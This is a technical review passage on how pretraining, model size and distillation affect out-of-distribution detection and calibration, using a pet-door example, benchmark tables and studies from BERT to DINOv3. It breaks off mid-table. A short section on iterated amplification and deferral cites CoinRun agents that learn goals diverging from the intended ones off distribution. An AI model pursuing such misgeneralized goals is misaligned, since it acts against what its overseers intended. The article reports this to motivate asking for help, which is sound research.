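# Effect of large-scale pretraining and model size on out-of-distribution detection

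## What it means for a model to notice an unfamiliar input

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying inputs that come from a different distribution than the data used to train or fine-tune a model. Inputs from the same distribution are called in-distribution. The task is needed because an ordinary classifier has no label for unfamiliar inputs. It divides its confidence among the labels it has, and it may put nearly all of that confidence on one label even when none is right.

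Statisticians have studied outliers for many decades, but the deep-learning version of the problem is recent. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the term "out-of-distribution detection" to Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They also introduced a simple test, which gives a trained classifier examples from a different dataset and checks whether its confidence drops. Since then, models have grown much larger, and most are now first trained on huge, general datasets. Researchers have asked whether either change makes models better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and what happens to that ability when a small model is trained to imitate a large one.

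### Kinds of unfamiliar input

A pet door might use a camera and a small classifier, trained on daytime photographs of cats and dogs, to open for either animal. At night the camera switches to infrared, and the family cat appears as a pale grey shape. This is covariate shift, in which a known kind of input changes in appearance. A fox at the door is an example of semantic shift, because the classifier has no label for a fox. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) further divides semantic shift into near and far out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. The fox is near OOD because it closely resembles the familiar animals, while a football rolling against the flap is far OOD.

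A rare input, or outlier, can still belong to the training distribution, like a hairless cat that appears twice among ten thousand training photographs.

The infrared cat has a correct label, so the best outcome is a confident "cat", but the fox has none, so the only good outcome is to flag it. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu et al., 2020) splits robustness into generalizing to OOD inputs where possible and detecting those that belong to no known class. A benchmark that counts every shifted input as something to flag penalizes a model for confidently and correctly recognizing the infrared cat.

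### Two basic scores

A neural classifier works in two stages. A feature extractor $e(x)$ turns the input $x$ into a long list of numbers, its features. A final layer then turns the features into one number $z_k$ per label, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p(y=k \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The maximum softmax probability is simply the largest of these:

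$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k \, p(y=k \mid x)$$

If an image of a cat produces logits of 3 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", the score is 0.95. An image of a fox that produces 1 and 0 scores 0.73, and a threshold of 0.9 would flag it. But a fox image that produces 5 and 0 scores 0.99 and passes. The softmax's exponential turns modest differences between logits into near-certainty, and Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that OOD inputs rarely produce an even spread of probability. They found that correctly classified inputs still tend to score higher than misclassified or OOD ones, which has been enough to keep the score in use. Nine years later, Li and colleagues still described it as highly competitive, even on the more sophisticated benchmarks.

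The second score ignores the logits and uses the features. Li and colleagues credit it to work by Lee and others from 2018. One runs the training data through the network, computes the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class $c$, and computes a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. A new input's score is its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average, with a minus sign so that higher means more familiar:

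$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c \, (e(x)-\mu_c)\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(e(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ does the scaling. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 1 among the pets, another has a standard deviation of 10, and the two are uncorrelated. A difference of 5 units from the average adds 25 to the distance on the first feature but only 0.25 on the second, because pets often differ by that much on the second feature.

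The softmax score measures how strongly the model favors one label over the others, and the Mahalanobis score measures how far the input lies from anything in the training set. A fox that looks much more like a dog than a cat can get a high softmax score even though its features lie well outside both the dog and cat clusters. But both scores depend on the same features, so neither can use a difference that the network never learned to represent.

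### Measuring detection

A score only ranks inputs. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the quality of that ranking without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Suppose four pets score 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, and two foxes score 0.92 and 0.60. The pet scores higher in six of the eight pet-fox pairs, so the AUROC is 75%, compared with the 50% expected from random scores.

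Researchers also use AUROC to measure how well a score ranks a model's right answers above its wrong ones. A high AUROC on this task does not guarantee a high one on detecting unfamiliar inputs, or the reverse, so a reported figure means little unless the reader knows which task it measures.

A working system needs a threshold, and here two similar-looking measures fix opposite error rates. FAR95, which Hendrycks and colleagues report, sets the threshold so that it catches 95% of the unfamiliar inputs, then counts the share of familiar ones wrongly flagged. FPR95 sets the threshold so that it keeps 95% of the familiar inputs, then counts the share of unfamiliar ones wrongly accepted. This second convention is the one in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), whose method cut the rate from 34.7% to 4.3%. For both, lower is better and chance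 is 95%. They are still not interchangeable, as two invented detectors show, each with 100 pets and 100 foxes:

| Where the confidence scores fall | AUROC | FPR95 | FAR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 foxes below every pet, 10 foxes above every pet | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| 90 pets above every fox, 10 pets below every fox | 90% | 100% | 10% |

In the first row, the detector rates ten foxes as more pet-like than any of the pets. It scores well on FPR95 but badly on FAR95, because catching 95 foxes means rejecting every pet. The second detector rates some pets as unusual but doesn't confidently mistake any foxes for pets. An engineer can set the FPR95 threshold from familiar data alone, whereas the FAR95 threshold requires a sample of the unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has before deployment.

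### Calibration is not ranking

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, compute it by sorting $N$ predictions into $m = 15$ bins of equal width by confidence and averaging the gaps:

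$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{|B_j|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_j) - \text{conf}(B_j)\big|$$

Here $|B_j|$ is the number of predictions in bin $j$, $\text{acc}(B_j)$ is the share of them that are correct, and $\text{conf}(B_j)$ is their average confidence.

Suppose two pet classifiers each get 80 of 100 photographs right. The first always gives a confidence of 0.80. Its ECE is zero, but its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong is 50%, because its confidence carries no information about which 20 answers are wrong. The second gives 0.99 when it is right and 0.98 when it is wrong. Its ECE is a poor 0.188, because its average confidence is 0.988 and its accuracy is 0.80, but its AUROC is 100%. Sending every answer with a confidence below 0.985 to someone else would catch all 20 mistakes and no correct answers.

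Galil and colleagues give a starker example with two stock-market models. Model A is right 95% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.95. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but it gives a confidence of 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. An investor who acts on B's predictions only when its confidence is 0.6 never loses. The ECE formula gives 0 for A and 0.40 for B. AUROC reflects B's advantage, but ECE does not. Galil and colleagues also note that it is easy to construct examples where the opposite is true.

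When a model must decide whether to seek help, ranking matters most, provided that someone can tune the threshold on suitable data. Calibration matters once the rule uses a literal probability, such as "answer only when at least 95% sure". A low ECE on cats and dogs doesn't show that the model is well calibrated on foxes.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and distillation

Pretraining is a long initial round of training on a large and varied collection of data, usually before anyone has chosen the final task. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, was pretrained to fill in words hidden from ordinary text. Hendrycks and colleagues put its pretraining data at roughly 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A model can instead be trained from scratch, starting from random weights and using only the data for the task. If the pet-door classifier were trained this way, it would have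 seen no animals except cats and dogs.

Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained model on a smaller dataset for one task. For their detection tests, Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned models on short movie reviews by critics, labeled only "positive" or "negative". Fine-tuning changes the network's features as well as its answers, and it rewards only distinctions that help predict the labels. Some researchers therefore leave the pretrained network unchanged, as a "frozen backbone", and compute scores from its features.

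Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher, which is usually larger. These outputs can include the teacher's uncertainty as well as its label, such as 0.7 for "dog" and 0.3 for "cat" on a blurry photograph. The purpose is to produce a model that needs less compute to run. But training compares the student with the teacher only on the inputs that the developers chose, so the two models' answers and confidence can differ on other inputs.

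### A student that should ask for help

Distillation is central to iterated amplification, an AI safety proposal from *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018). The scheme aims to provide a training signal for tasks too hard for a person to judge directly. A human expert $H$ breaks a question into subquestions, copies of the current model $X$ answer them, and $H$ combines the answers. This system, called $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$, is slow but somewhat more capable than $X$ alone, so $X$ learns to predict the system's answers directly. The improved $X$ then replaces the old one in the system, and the cycle repeats.

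Christiano and colleagues tested their method on five toy problems, such as applying a permutation of 64 items up to 64 times, with a hand-coded program in place of the human. The model learned the tasks almost as fast as it would have from the true answers. It needed tens of thousands of worked decompositions, while ordinary supervised training needed tens of millions of solved examples. One of the simplifications they list is that the training questions must include the questions of interest and every subquestion that arises along the way. In the toy problems they could start from a distribution that already met this condition, but in a realistic setting the designer would have to construct one.

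The published algorithm has no step in which the fast student, once trained, can return a question from outside that range. Online discussion of the scheme in 2018 considered such a step, in which the student answers routine questions itself and returns unfamiliar or high-stakes ones to the slow, trusted system. This works like a cascade, where a model that needs less compute answers first and passes some inputs to a stronger one. Passing an input on is called deferral. At the pet door, the camera would decide the easy cases and send the rest to a large model on a remote server, or to the owner.

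A student that is confidently wrong does not send the input to the remote model. If the fox scores 0.99, the latch opens and the remote model receives nothing, no matter how well it recognizes foxes. Sending high-stakes inputs to the remote model has the same weakness, because the student must first recognize that the stakes are high. The missed cases also go unrecorded, so if engineers retrain the student on the inputs it deferred, the new data will not include its confident mistakes.

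Random checks avoid that blind spot, but they can take a very long time to reach a rare input. In an earlier essay, *human in the counterfactual loop*, Christiano imagined a system that predicts what a human overseer would say about each decision and acts on the prediction. It consults the real human only at random, perhaps 0.001% of the time. These checks don't depend on the student's confidence, so they can catch a confident mistake. But at one fox a week, the owner would wait about 1,900 years on average for the first check that involved one. Between checks, the system relies entirely on its predictions, and Christiano names a wrong prediction of what the human would approve as the remaining way to fail.

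Christiano was unsure how models would behave on unfamiliar inputs. In a 2018 post titled *Prize for probable problems*, he offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. In the comments, he wrote that he suspected training techniques could prevent catastrophic failures off distribution. He was less confident of this than of his other main assumption, that a model can learn to stay open to correction, and he called even that assumption "far from certain".

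*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* provides some direct evidence that agents benefit from asking for help in unfamiliar situations. It tested agents in CoinRun, a simple video game in which agents are known to learn a goal that matches the intended one during training but departs from it later. The agents could ask a supervisor for help, and the paper compared several rules for when they should ask. Asking consistently improved performance, but whether an agent asks before it makes a mistake depends on its ability to detect that something is new.

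### Unfamiliar to which model?

Whether an input is unfamiliar depends on the particular model's training data. The fox is new to the camera's student model but familiar to the remote teacher, which was trained on pictures of thousands of species. Such an input is ideal to defer because the teacher can answer it well, but it is also the kind that the student's training least prepared it to notice. Conversely, infrared images from this garden may be familiar to a student fine-tuned on a year of them but unfamiliar to the larger teacher, whose training data included few like them. When an input is new to both models, deferring it helps little unless the teacher at least flags the problem.

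Benchmarks usually define "unfamiliar" by the fine-tuning dataset and its labels, but a pretrained model may have seen similar material before the test. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues gave their movie-review classifiers posts from internet newsgroups about motorcycles and computer hardware. The posts were OOD relative to the reviews, but not necessarily unfamiliar to a model pretrained on billions of words of general text. This earlier exposure could be a real advantage of pretraining, and a desirable one in a deployed system, but using it to detect OOD inputs is different from recognizing an input unlike anything in the model's training.

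### Three comparisons that are easy to mix

The effects of pretraining, model size and distillation on how well a model notices unfamiliar inputs need separate evidence. This means comparing a pretrained model with one trained from scratch, a large model with a small one given the same kind of training, and a distilled student with its own teacher. Published experiments often vary several of these factors at once. Among the models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, BERT differs from the older word-vector models in architecture and size as well as in pretraining. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, differs from the large version of BERT mainly in having more pretraining data. DistilBERT is both smaller than BERT and a product of distillation, so a difference in performance between those two could come from either cause.

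To isolate the effect of distillation, Galil and colleagues compare pairs of models that have the same architecture and differ only in whether distillation was part of the training. This design is right for testing whether distillation helps a small model. For a cascade, however, the relevant comparison is between the small model and the large one behind it, because a distilled model can recognize novelty better than the same model trained without distillation and still do worse than its teacher.

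## Experiments comparing pretrained models with models trained from scratch

The cleanest way to test the effect of pretraining is to train two copies of the same network on the same task, one starting from random weights and the other from pretrained weights. Few experiments closely follow this design.

### Movie-review classifiers shown other kinds of text

Hendrycks and colleagues ran the best-known comparison on text in 2020. They trained classifiers on SST-2, a dataset of critics' movie reviews, and recorded each one's maximum softmax probability on test reviews and on text from five other sources, none of which were used in training. These sources were a collection of newsgroup posts, the English halves of the translation datasets Multi30K (captions of photographs) and WMT16, and the datasets RTE and SNLI, which consist of sentence pairs for testing logical inference.

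The simplest classifier, bag-of-words, uses only which words occur, not their order. Six others started from word2vec or GloVe, which assign each word a vector, a fixed list of numbers learned from a large body of text. They combined these vectors by averaging them or by using either an LSTM (a network that processes one word at a time) or a convolutional network (which processes short runs of words). The rest were pretrained Transformers, the architecture behind BERT and most later language models.

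| Classifier | Accuracy on SST-2 | Mean FAR95 | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | 80.6% | 88.4% | 54.2% |
| word2vec, averaged | 81.4% | 86.2% | 51.8% |
| GloVe, averaged | 80.3% | 76.9% | 64.5% |
| word2vec, LSTM | 87.5% | 92.2% | 49.3% |
| GloVe, LSTM | 87.4% | 85.4% | 60.4% |
| word2vec, convolutional | 85.3% | 66.9% | 69.5% |
| GloVe, convolutional | 84.8% | 63.1% | 72.5% |
| BERT Base | 91.9% | 33.0% | 88.1% |
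| BERT Large | 93.6% | 30.5% | 88.4% |
| RoBERTa | 95.6% | 43.0% | 88.7% |

Bag-of-words and the word2vec LSTM were close to chance on both measures. On the newsgroup posts, bag-of-words had an AUROC of 17%, so it was usually more confident about a post than about a movie review. BERT Base scored 83% on the same posts. DistilBERT fell between the word-vector models and BERT. BERT Large had the best result, but at its mean FAR95, a filter that caught 95% of the out-of-distribution text would also flag almost a third of the ordinary reviews.

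RoBERTa has the highest mean AUROC in the table, but its FAR95 is ten points worse than BERT Base's. A few unfamiliar inputs that receive high confidence can make FAR95 much worse while AUROC stays high. Most of the difference comes from two test sets. On the photo captions, RoBERTa's AUROC was 89% and BERT Large's was 91%, but their FAR95s were 61% and 23%. On WMT16, the AUROCs were 83% and 85%, and the FAR95s were 65% and 44%.

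A hypothetical example reproduces RoBERTa's caption figures. Suppose 92 of 100 captions get lower confidence scores than 93 of 100 reviews, and the other eight captions score above 61 of the reviews and below 39. The AUROC is 0.92 × 0.93 + 0.08 × 0.39, or about 89%. But catching 95 captions requires a threshold above the scores of three of those eight, which also flags 61 reviews. A cascade that has to catch nearly every unfamiliar input would do better with either version of BERT, despite RoBERTa's higher AUROC.

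The experiment doesn't isolate how much of the gap between BERT and the older models comes from pretraining. The word-vector classifiers were not trained entirely from scratch, because their word vectors are pretrained. Architecture also matters a great deal. With the same GloVe vectors, replacing the LSTM with a convolutional network cut the mean FAR95 from 85.4% to 63.1% without additional pretraining. Replacing the convolutional network with BERT Base cut it by another 30 points, but that changed the architecture and model size as well as the pretraining. The experiment is good evidence that pretrained Transformers beat the models they replaced, but it doesn't show how a Transformer of BERT's size would have scored if trained only on the movie reviews.

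### One image network with two starting points

In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) came closer to isolating the effect of pretraining, this time on image classification. They used the same convolutional network throughout, a Wide ResNet, and either started it from random weights or pretrained it on shrunken photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They then trained it to classify the tiny photographs in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes, and the images in Tiny ImageNet, which has 200. They again used the maximum softmax probability as the score, and tested each task with eight sets of unfamiliar images, ranging from random noise to photographs of places.

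On CIFAR-10, pretraining raised the AUROC on all eight sets, and the mean went from 91.5% to 94.5%. The other two tasks were less uniform:

| Unfamiliar images | CIFAR-100, from scratch | CIFAR-100, pretrained | Tiny ImageNet, from scratch | Tiny ImageNet, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 48.8% | 96.5% | 49.4% | 67.4% |
| Rademacher (two-valued) noise | 52.3% | 98.8% | 70.7% | 75.0% |
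| Blobs | 85.9% | 89.6% | 76.2% | 69.5% |
| Textures | 73.5% | 79.7% | 68.7% | 72.4% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 74.5% | 79.6% | 86.6% | 89.1% |
| Places (Places365) | 74.1% | 74.6% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 70.5% | 70.9% | 73.2% | 71.6% |
| Other objects (CIFAR-10 or ImageNet-21K) | 75.5% | 75.3% | 72.7% | 71.7% |
| Mean | 69.4% | 83.1% | 71.8% | 73.9% |

Most of the gain of almost 14 points on CIFAR-100 comes from the two kinds of noise. Without them, the mean over the remaining six sets rose only from 75.7% to 78.3%. On Tiny ImageNet, pretraining made detection worse on four of the eight sets, and without the Gaussian noise the mean fell from 75.0% to 74.8%. Noise is about as far out of distribution as an image can be, and deployed cameras rarely encounter it. On photographs of places and unfamiliar objects, which a real system is more likely to encounter, pretraining did close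 to nothing for CIFAR-100 and made detection slightly worse for Tiny ImageNet.

The Tiny ImageNet comparison is also the strictest of the three, because Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika removed Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes from the pretraining images so that earlier exposure to them would not inflate the result.

Pretraining improved calibration on familiar test images more evenly. The measure was root mean square calibration error, which is similar to ECE but squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them. It fell from 6.4% to 2.9% on CIFAR-10, from 13.3% to 3.6% on CIFAR-100 and from 8.5% to 4.2% on Tiny ImageNet. However, the networks trained from scratch made 100 passes over the task's data, while the pretrained ones made only 10 or 20. Longer training can itself raise confidence, so part of the improvement may come from shorter training, although pretraining makes such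 short training workable.

### Near-OOD images and Vision Transformers

Detecting CIFAR-10 images with a network trained on CIFAR-100 is a near-OOD problem, since both datasets show animals and vehicles at the same low resolution. Pretraining left the Wide ResNet's AUROC on this pair unchanged at about 75%. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) reached 96% on the same pair in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

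Fort and colleagues took Vision Transformers already pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a labeled collection with roughly 21,000 categories, and fine-tuned all of their weights on CIFAR-100. Vision Transformers cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. The best single model of this size combined a Vision Transformer with a convolutional front end. It scored 96.23% with the Mahalanobis distance and 92.08% with the maximum softmax probability, compared with a previous record of about 85%. A larger Vision Transformer reached 97.98%, and an ensemble of several Vision Transformers reached 98.11%.

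To judge how hard the task is, one of the researchers sorted 3,780 of the images by hand and got an AUROC of about 96%. Some of the model's remaining errors seem to come from mislabeled images. The CIFAR-10 images that the model scored as most in-distribution included a fox labeled "cat" and a kangaroo labeled "deer".

An AUROC of 96.23% still leaves a sizable error rate at a strict threshold. A detector set to catch 95% of the CIFAR-10 images would wrongly flag 18.73% of the CIFAR-100 ones. (The paper prints this figure as FPR95, but its definition matches FAR95.)

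The jump from 85% to 96% can't be attributed to pretraining alone, because the earlier record came from a different method on a different architecture. Fort and colleagues also tested Big Transfer, a family of convolutional networks pretrained on the same ImageNet-21k images. Its smaller version scored 81.71%, below the old record, and its larger version scored 90.10%. MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolutions nor attention, scored 95.31%. Large-scale pretraining therefore didn't guarantee good near-OOD detection, and some architectures benefited from it much more than others.

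The same paper includes an experiment on bacterial DNA. Laboratories that sequence bacteria constantly find species that no classifier has a label for. Fort and colleagues trained a classifier on ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 and tested it on 60 classes discovered after 2016, using fragments of 250 DNA letters. With the Mahalanobis distance, a convolutional network without pretraining had an AUROC of 64.75%, while a BERT-style network first pretrained to fill in hidden DNA letters had 77.49%. This is a large gain, but the pretrained model would still flag 68% of the familiar fragments in order to catch 95% of the new ones. Its pretraining data also included unlabeled sequences from another 60 unfamiliar classes set aside for validation, so the network had seen bacteria beyond its ten labeled classes, although these 60 were different from the test classes.

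### Confidence when the domain changes

Some unfamiliar inputs, like the infrared cat, still have a correct label, and for these, accurate confidence matters more than detection. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) measured ECE on such inputs. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and two older models, DA and ESIM, on three tasks, then tested each model on a harder dataset from a different source. DA and ESIM both used GloVe vectors, and ESIM also used LSTMs.

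The pretrained models, BERT and RoBERTa, had lower expected calibration error (ECE) on new data in two of the three tasks. In natural language inference, which is judging whether one sentence follows from another, ECE on new genres of text was 12.78% for ESIM, 7.03% for BERT and 3.62% for RoBERTa. In choosing the most plausible continuation of a sentence, ECE on HellaSWAG, a dataset designed to fool pretrained models, was 40.37% for DA, 19.57% for ESIM and about 12% for both pretrained models. In paraphrase detection, where the data changed from Quora questions to Twitter posts, ESIM had the lowest ECE at 8.38%, followed by BERT at 8.51% and RoBERTa at 9.55%, although both pretrained models were more accurate.

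This comparison has the same weakness as the one on movie reviews, but the difference in model size is even greater. DA has 382,000 parameters and ESIM has 4 million, while each pretrained model has 110 million. A small change to fine-tuning also mattered more than the choice of model. With label smoothing, which trains the model toward 90% confidence in the correct label instead of 100%, RoBERTa's ECE on HellaSWAG fell from 11.93% to 2.14%. However, its calibration on familiar data got worse, with ECE rising from 1.76% to 8.81%.

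Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, dispute that pretraining improves calibration at all. Their study is the better-controlled one on text because they compare T5, a pretrained Transformer from Google, with the same network started from random weights, as well as with an LSTM and two word-counting models. They also measure the average confidence of a model's wrong answers, which ECE leaves out, and find that pretraining consistently raised it.

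Chen and colleagues argue that pretraining helps a model fit the training data more closely, which raises both accuracy and confidence. ECE can fall while accuracy is rising quickly, but it rises once accuracy levels off, because further fitting then increases only confidence. Earlier studies could therefore have found that pretraining helps because they used tasks on which accuracy could still improve. Chen and colleagues conclude that pretrained models mostly fail to assign low confidence to their wrong predictions.

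Their comparison of pretrained models with models trained from scratch used in-distribution test data, so it does not establish what happens under distribution shift. A separate experiment gives an idea of how badly a pretrained model can do under such a shift. They fine-tuned T5 on MNLI, a language-inference dataset on which it got 86.5% right with an average confidence of 95%. On ANLI, a much harder dataset for the same task, it got 31% right with an average confidence of 86%. It was also slightly more confident on ANLI when wrong than when right, so a confidence threshold would not pick out the answers that need checking.

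Two other studies narrow the claim further. *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) compared several pretrained models and found their calibration fairly consistent across domains, except for XLNet, whose calibration worsened most under a shift. The choice of pretrained model therefore makes some difference. In *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) trained most of the models from the movie-review experiment on data with some of the labels flipped. The study measured accuracy after this training and did not test detection of unfamiliar inputs, so the robustness in its title is not out-of-distribution detection. Its conclusion is also based on how far accuracy fell rather than on final accuracy. With 30% of the labels flipped, RoBERTa fell from 94.85% to 88.65%, which was still about eight points above averaged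 word2vec vectors, which fell only from 80.76% to 80.53%.

The most extensive recent evidence comes from image classification and favors pretraining. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as mammograms from different scanners, chest X-rays from a second collection and wildlife photographs from new locations. They trained some models from scratch and fine-tuned others from large pretrained networks such as CLIP, which learned from pairs of images and captions, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone. Under shift, the fine-tuned models were better calibrated, even compared with models trained from scratch whose confidence had been corrected after training with a strong method.

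Roschewitz and colleagues came very close to isolating the effect of pretraining by comparing Vision Transformers of the same size, one trained from scratch and one started from DINOv2. They found that the improvement in calibration came from pretraining, not size. Among the models trained from scratch, calibration tended to get worse as size increased. Pretrained models still benefited from later correction, as did those trained from scratch: adjusting the confidence scores using a few unrelated photographs of textures improved calibration under shift for both groups.

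The disagreement with Chen and colleagues is probably smaller than it looks, because a pretrained model can have a lower expected calibration error (ECE) by making fewer mistakes and still be more confident in the mistakes that remain. In all eight of Roschewitz and colleagues' tasks, every test image has a correct label, so the study covers known classes under changed conditions, such as a cat seen in infrared, and not new classes, such as a fox.

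### Why would pretraining help?

Pretrained models are usually more accurate, but Hendrycks and colleagues reject this as the explanation for their better detection. Their results on movie reviews support them, since the two LSTMs were more accurate than the two convolutional networks but much worse at detection. Fort and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-100, where the larger Big Transfer model was slightly more accurate than the basic Vision Transformer (91.55% against 90.95%) but had an AUROC more than five points lower. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide for choosing between architectures. It is much more closely linked to detection within one family of models, where it is a reasonable guide to which version will detect best. When Fort and colleagues saved a Vision Transformer at successive stages of fine-tuning, its AUROC rose with its accuracy, and larger Vision Transformers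 followed nearly the same relationship.

The amount of pretraining data alone does not explain the gap either. GloVe learned its word vectors from roughly 840 billion tokens, about 280 times as many as the roughly 3 billion used to train BERT, yet the GloVe classifiers had mean FAR95s of 63% to 85%, compared with 33% for BERT Base. The comparison is limited because GloVe stores only one vector per word, whatever the context, so the classifiers still have to learn how to combine words from the movie reviews. It therefore rules out data volume as a sufficient cause, but does not show that more data would be useless to a given Transformer. Comparing RoBERTa with BERT Large is a fairer test of that. RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more data, had a mean AUROC 0.3 points higher but a FAR95 12.5 points worse.

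CLIP is further evidence that a large pretraining dataset doesn't guarantee good out-of-distribution detection. It was trained on 400 million image-text pairs, but when Fort and colleagues gave it only the names of the CIFAR-100 classes, without fine-tuning, it detected CIFAR-10 images as out-of-distribution with an AUROC of 69.49%. Adding the names of the ten CIFAR-10 classes raised this to 94.68%. CLIP's features evidently distinguished the two datasets, but the detection score didn't fully reflect the difference without the names of the unfamiliar classes, which a deployed system usually doesn't have in advance.

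A third possible factor is the diversity of the pretraining data. RoBERTa was pretrained on more text, and more varied text, than BERT, and Hendrycks and colleagues found that it kept more of its accuracy on new kinds of text. Its mixed detection results suggest that diversity helps a model answer unfamiliar inputs correctly more than it helps the model detect them. Pretraining data can also be useful without being very diverse. The DNA model learned only from bacterial sequences. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika's network had a calibration error on CIFAR-10 of 6.4% when trained from scratch, 2.9% when pretrained on ImageNet, whose pictures mostly center on objects, and 3.1% when pretrained on photographs of places.

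The last candidate is the self-supervised objective, in which a model learns without human labels, by predicting hidden parts of its input or from some other signal in the data. Training a model to predict hidden words or DNA letters encourages it to learn about the whole input, not only what separates the labels. Fort and colleagues tested this on images by comparing a Vision Transformer pretrained without labels, using a method called DINO, with one pretrained on labels. They stopped fine-tuning the second model early so that both had an accuracy of about 89% on CIFAR-100. The model pretrained on labels was the better detector, with an AUROC of 93.05% compared with 88.78% for DINO. Self-supervision can produce good detectors, as it does with BERT, but it is not necessary.

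Fort and colleagues suggest instead that pretraining makes a classifier less prone to shortcuts, meaning superficial cues that happen to predict the label in the training data. For example, a network that recognizes cats by the garden fence behind them is likely to confidently label a fox in front of the same fence as a cat. They did not test this intuition, and *The Reliability Paradox* (2024) gives some reason to doubt it. It examined pretrained language models before and after fine-tuning and found that those that appeared well calibrated often relied more on shortcuts. Low calibration error on familiar data is thus weak evidence that what a model has learned will generalize to other data.

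None of these four properties accounts for the results alone. The successful cases may share richer features, including distinctions that the final task's labels would never have taught. Fine-tuning can then erase some of these features. *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) links this loss to poorer calibration. For detection, *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023) used distances between features and found that language models without fine-tuning were nearly perfect at detecting text from another domain and beat every fine-tuned version. Pretrained features place all the text from one domain in a single cluster. Fine-tuning splits that cluster into one per label, and text from another domain can then land near one of them.

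Without fine-tuning, the same models were the worst at detecting new classes within a familiar domain. This also holds for images. Fort and colleagues gave a simple classifier one labeled example of each CIFAR-10 class and had it separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. Its AUROC was 98.70% with features fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, but 88.73% with the original pretrained features. If the pattern carries over to the pet door, a frozen backbone would be better at detecting a football rolling against the flap, and a fine-tuned one would be better at detecting a fox.

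## Experiments that change only the size of a pretrained model

On movie reviews, BERT Large detected unfamiliar text only slightly better than BERT Base. Two sizes are too few to show a trend, but many models now come in a range of sizes, and researchers can run them all on the same task. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) is the broadest such study. It covers 59 pairings of a backbone and a detection task, 51 for images and 8 for text.

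In these experiments, every backbone was kept frozen and the detectors were given only unlabeled in-distribution examples. Freezing the backbones avoids a possible confound, because a small model might lose more of its useful features during fine-tuning than a large one would.

### Two detectors that need no labels

The simpler detector fits a single Gaussian, the bell curve extended to many dimensions, to all the familiar data. Because it has no labels, it can't compute separate averages for classes such as cats and dogs, so it scores a new input by its Mahalanobis distance from the overall average instead of the nearest class average. If a fox's features fell halfway between the cats and the dogs, they would be close to the overall average, and the detector would classify the fox as familiar.

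The other detector, ReSCOPED, measures what the data look like close to each point. It trains a small diffusion model, with about 8 million parameters, on the same frozen features. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from data, and to do that it must estimate, at any point $z$, the direction in which the data get denser. This direction is a vector $s(z)$, the gradient of the log-density. ReSCOPED divides its squared length by a measure of the local curvature:

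$$T(z) = \frac{\|s(z)\|^2}{-\operatorname{Tr}\,(\nabla_z s(z))}$$

For a standard Gaussian with 1,000 features, for example, $s(z) = -z$ and the denominator is 1,000, so $T(z) = \|z\|^2/1000$. Almost every sample lies about 31.6 units from the center, the square root of 1,000, so its $T$ is about 1. Samples practically never fall at the center, where $T$ is 0, but a detector based on density alone would rate the center as the most familiar point because density is highest there.

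Real features are not Gaussian, and their usual value of $T$ may not be 1. ReSCOPED therefore computes $T$ for the familiar examples, estimates how common each value is, and flags new inputs whose value is rare. Training the diffusion model takes two minutes on one GPU.

### Image models of three sizes

DINOv3 is a family of image models from Meta that learn without labels. Barkley and colleagues tested the versions S, B and L, with 21 million, 86 million and 300 million parameters. For the CIFAR tests they shrank all images to 32 by 32 pixels before enlarging them again, so that a difference in sharpness would not give the answer away. The harder tests use 200 ImageNet classes as the familiar data and two sets of near-OOD photographs, SSB-hard and NINCO. The figures are AUROCs:

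| Familiar and unfamiliar data | Gaussian, S | Gaussian, B | Gaussian, L | ReSCOPED, S | ReSCOPED, B | ReSCOPED, L |
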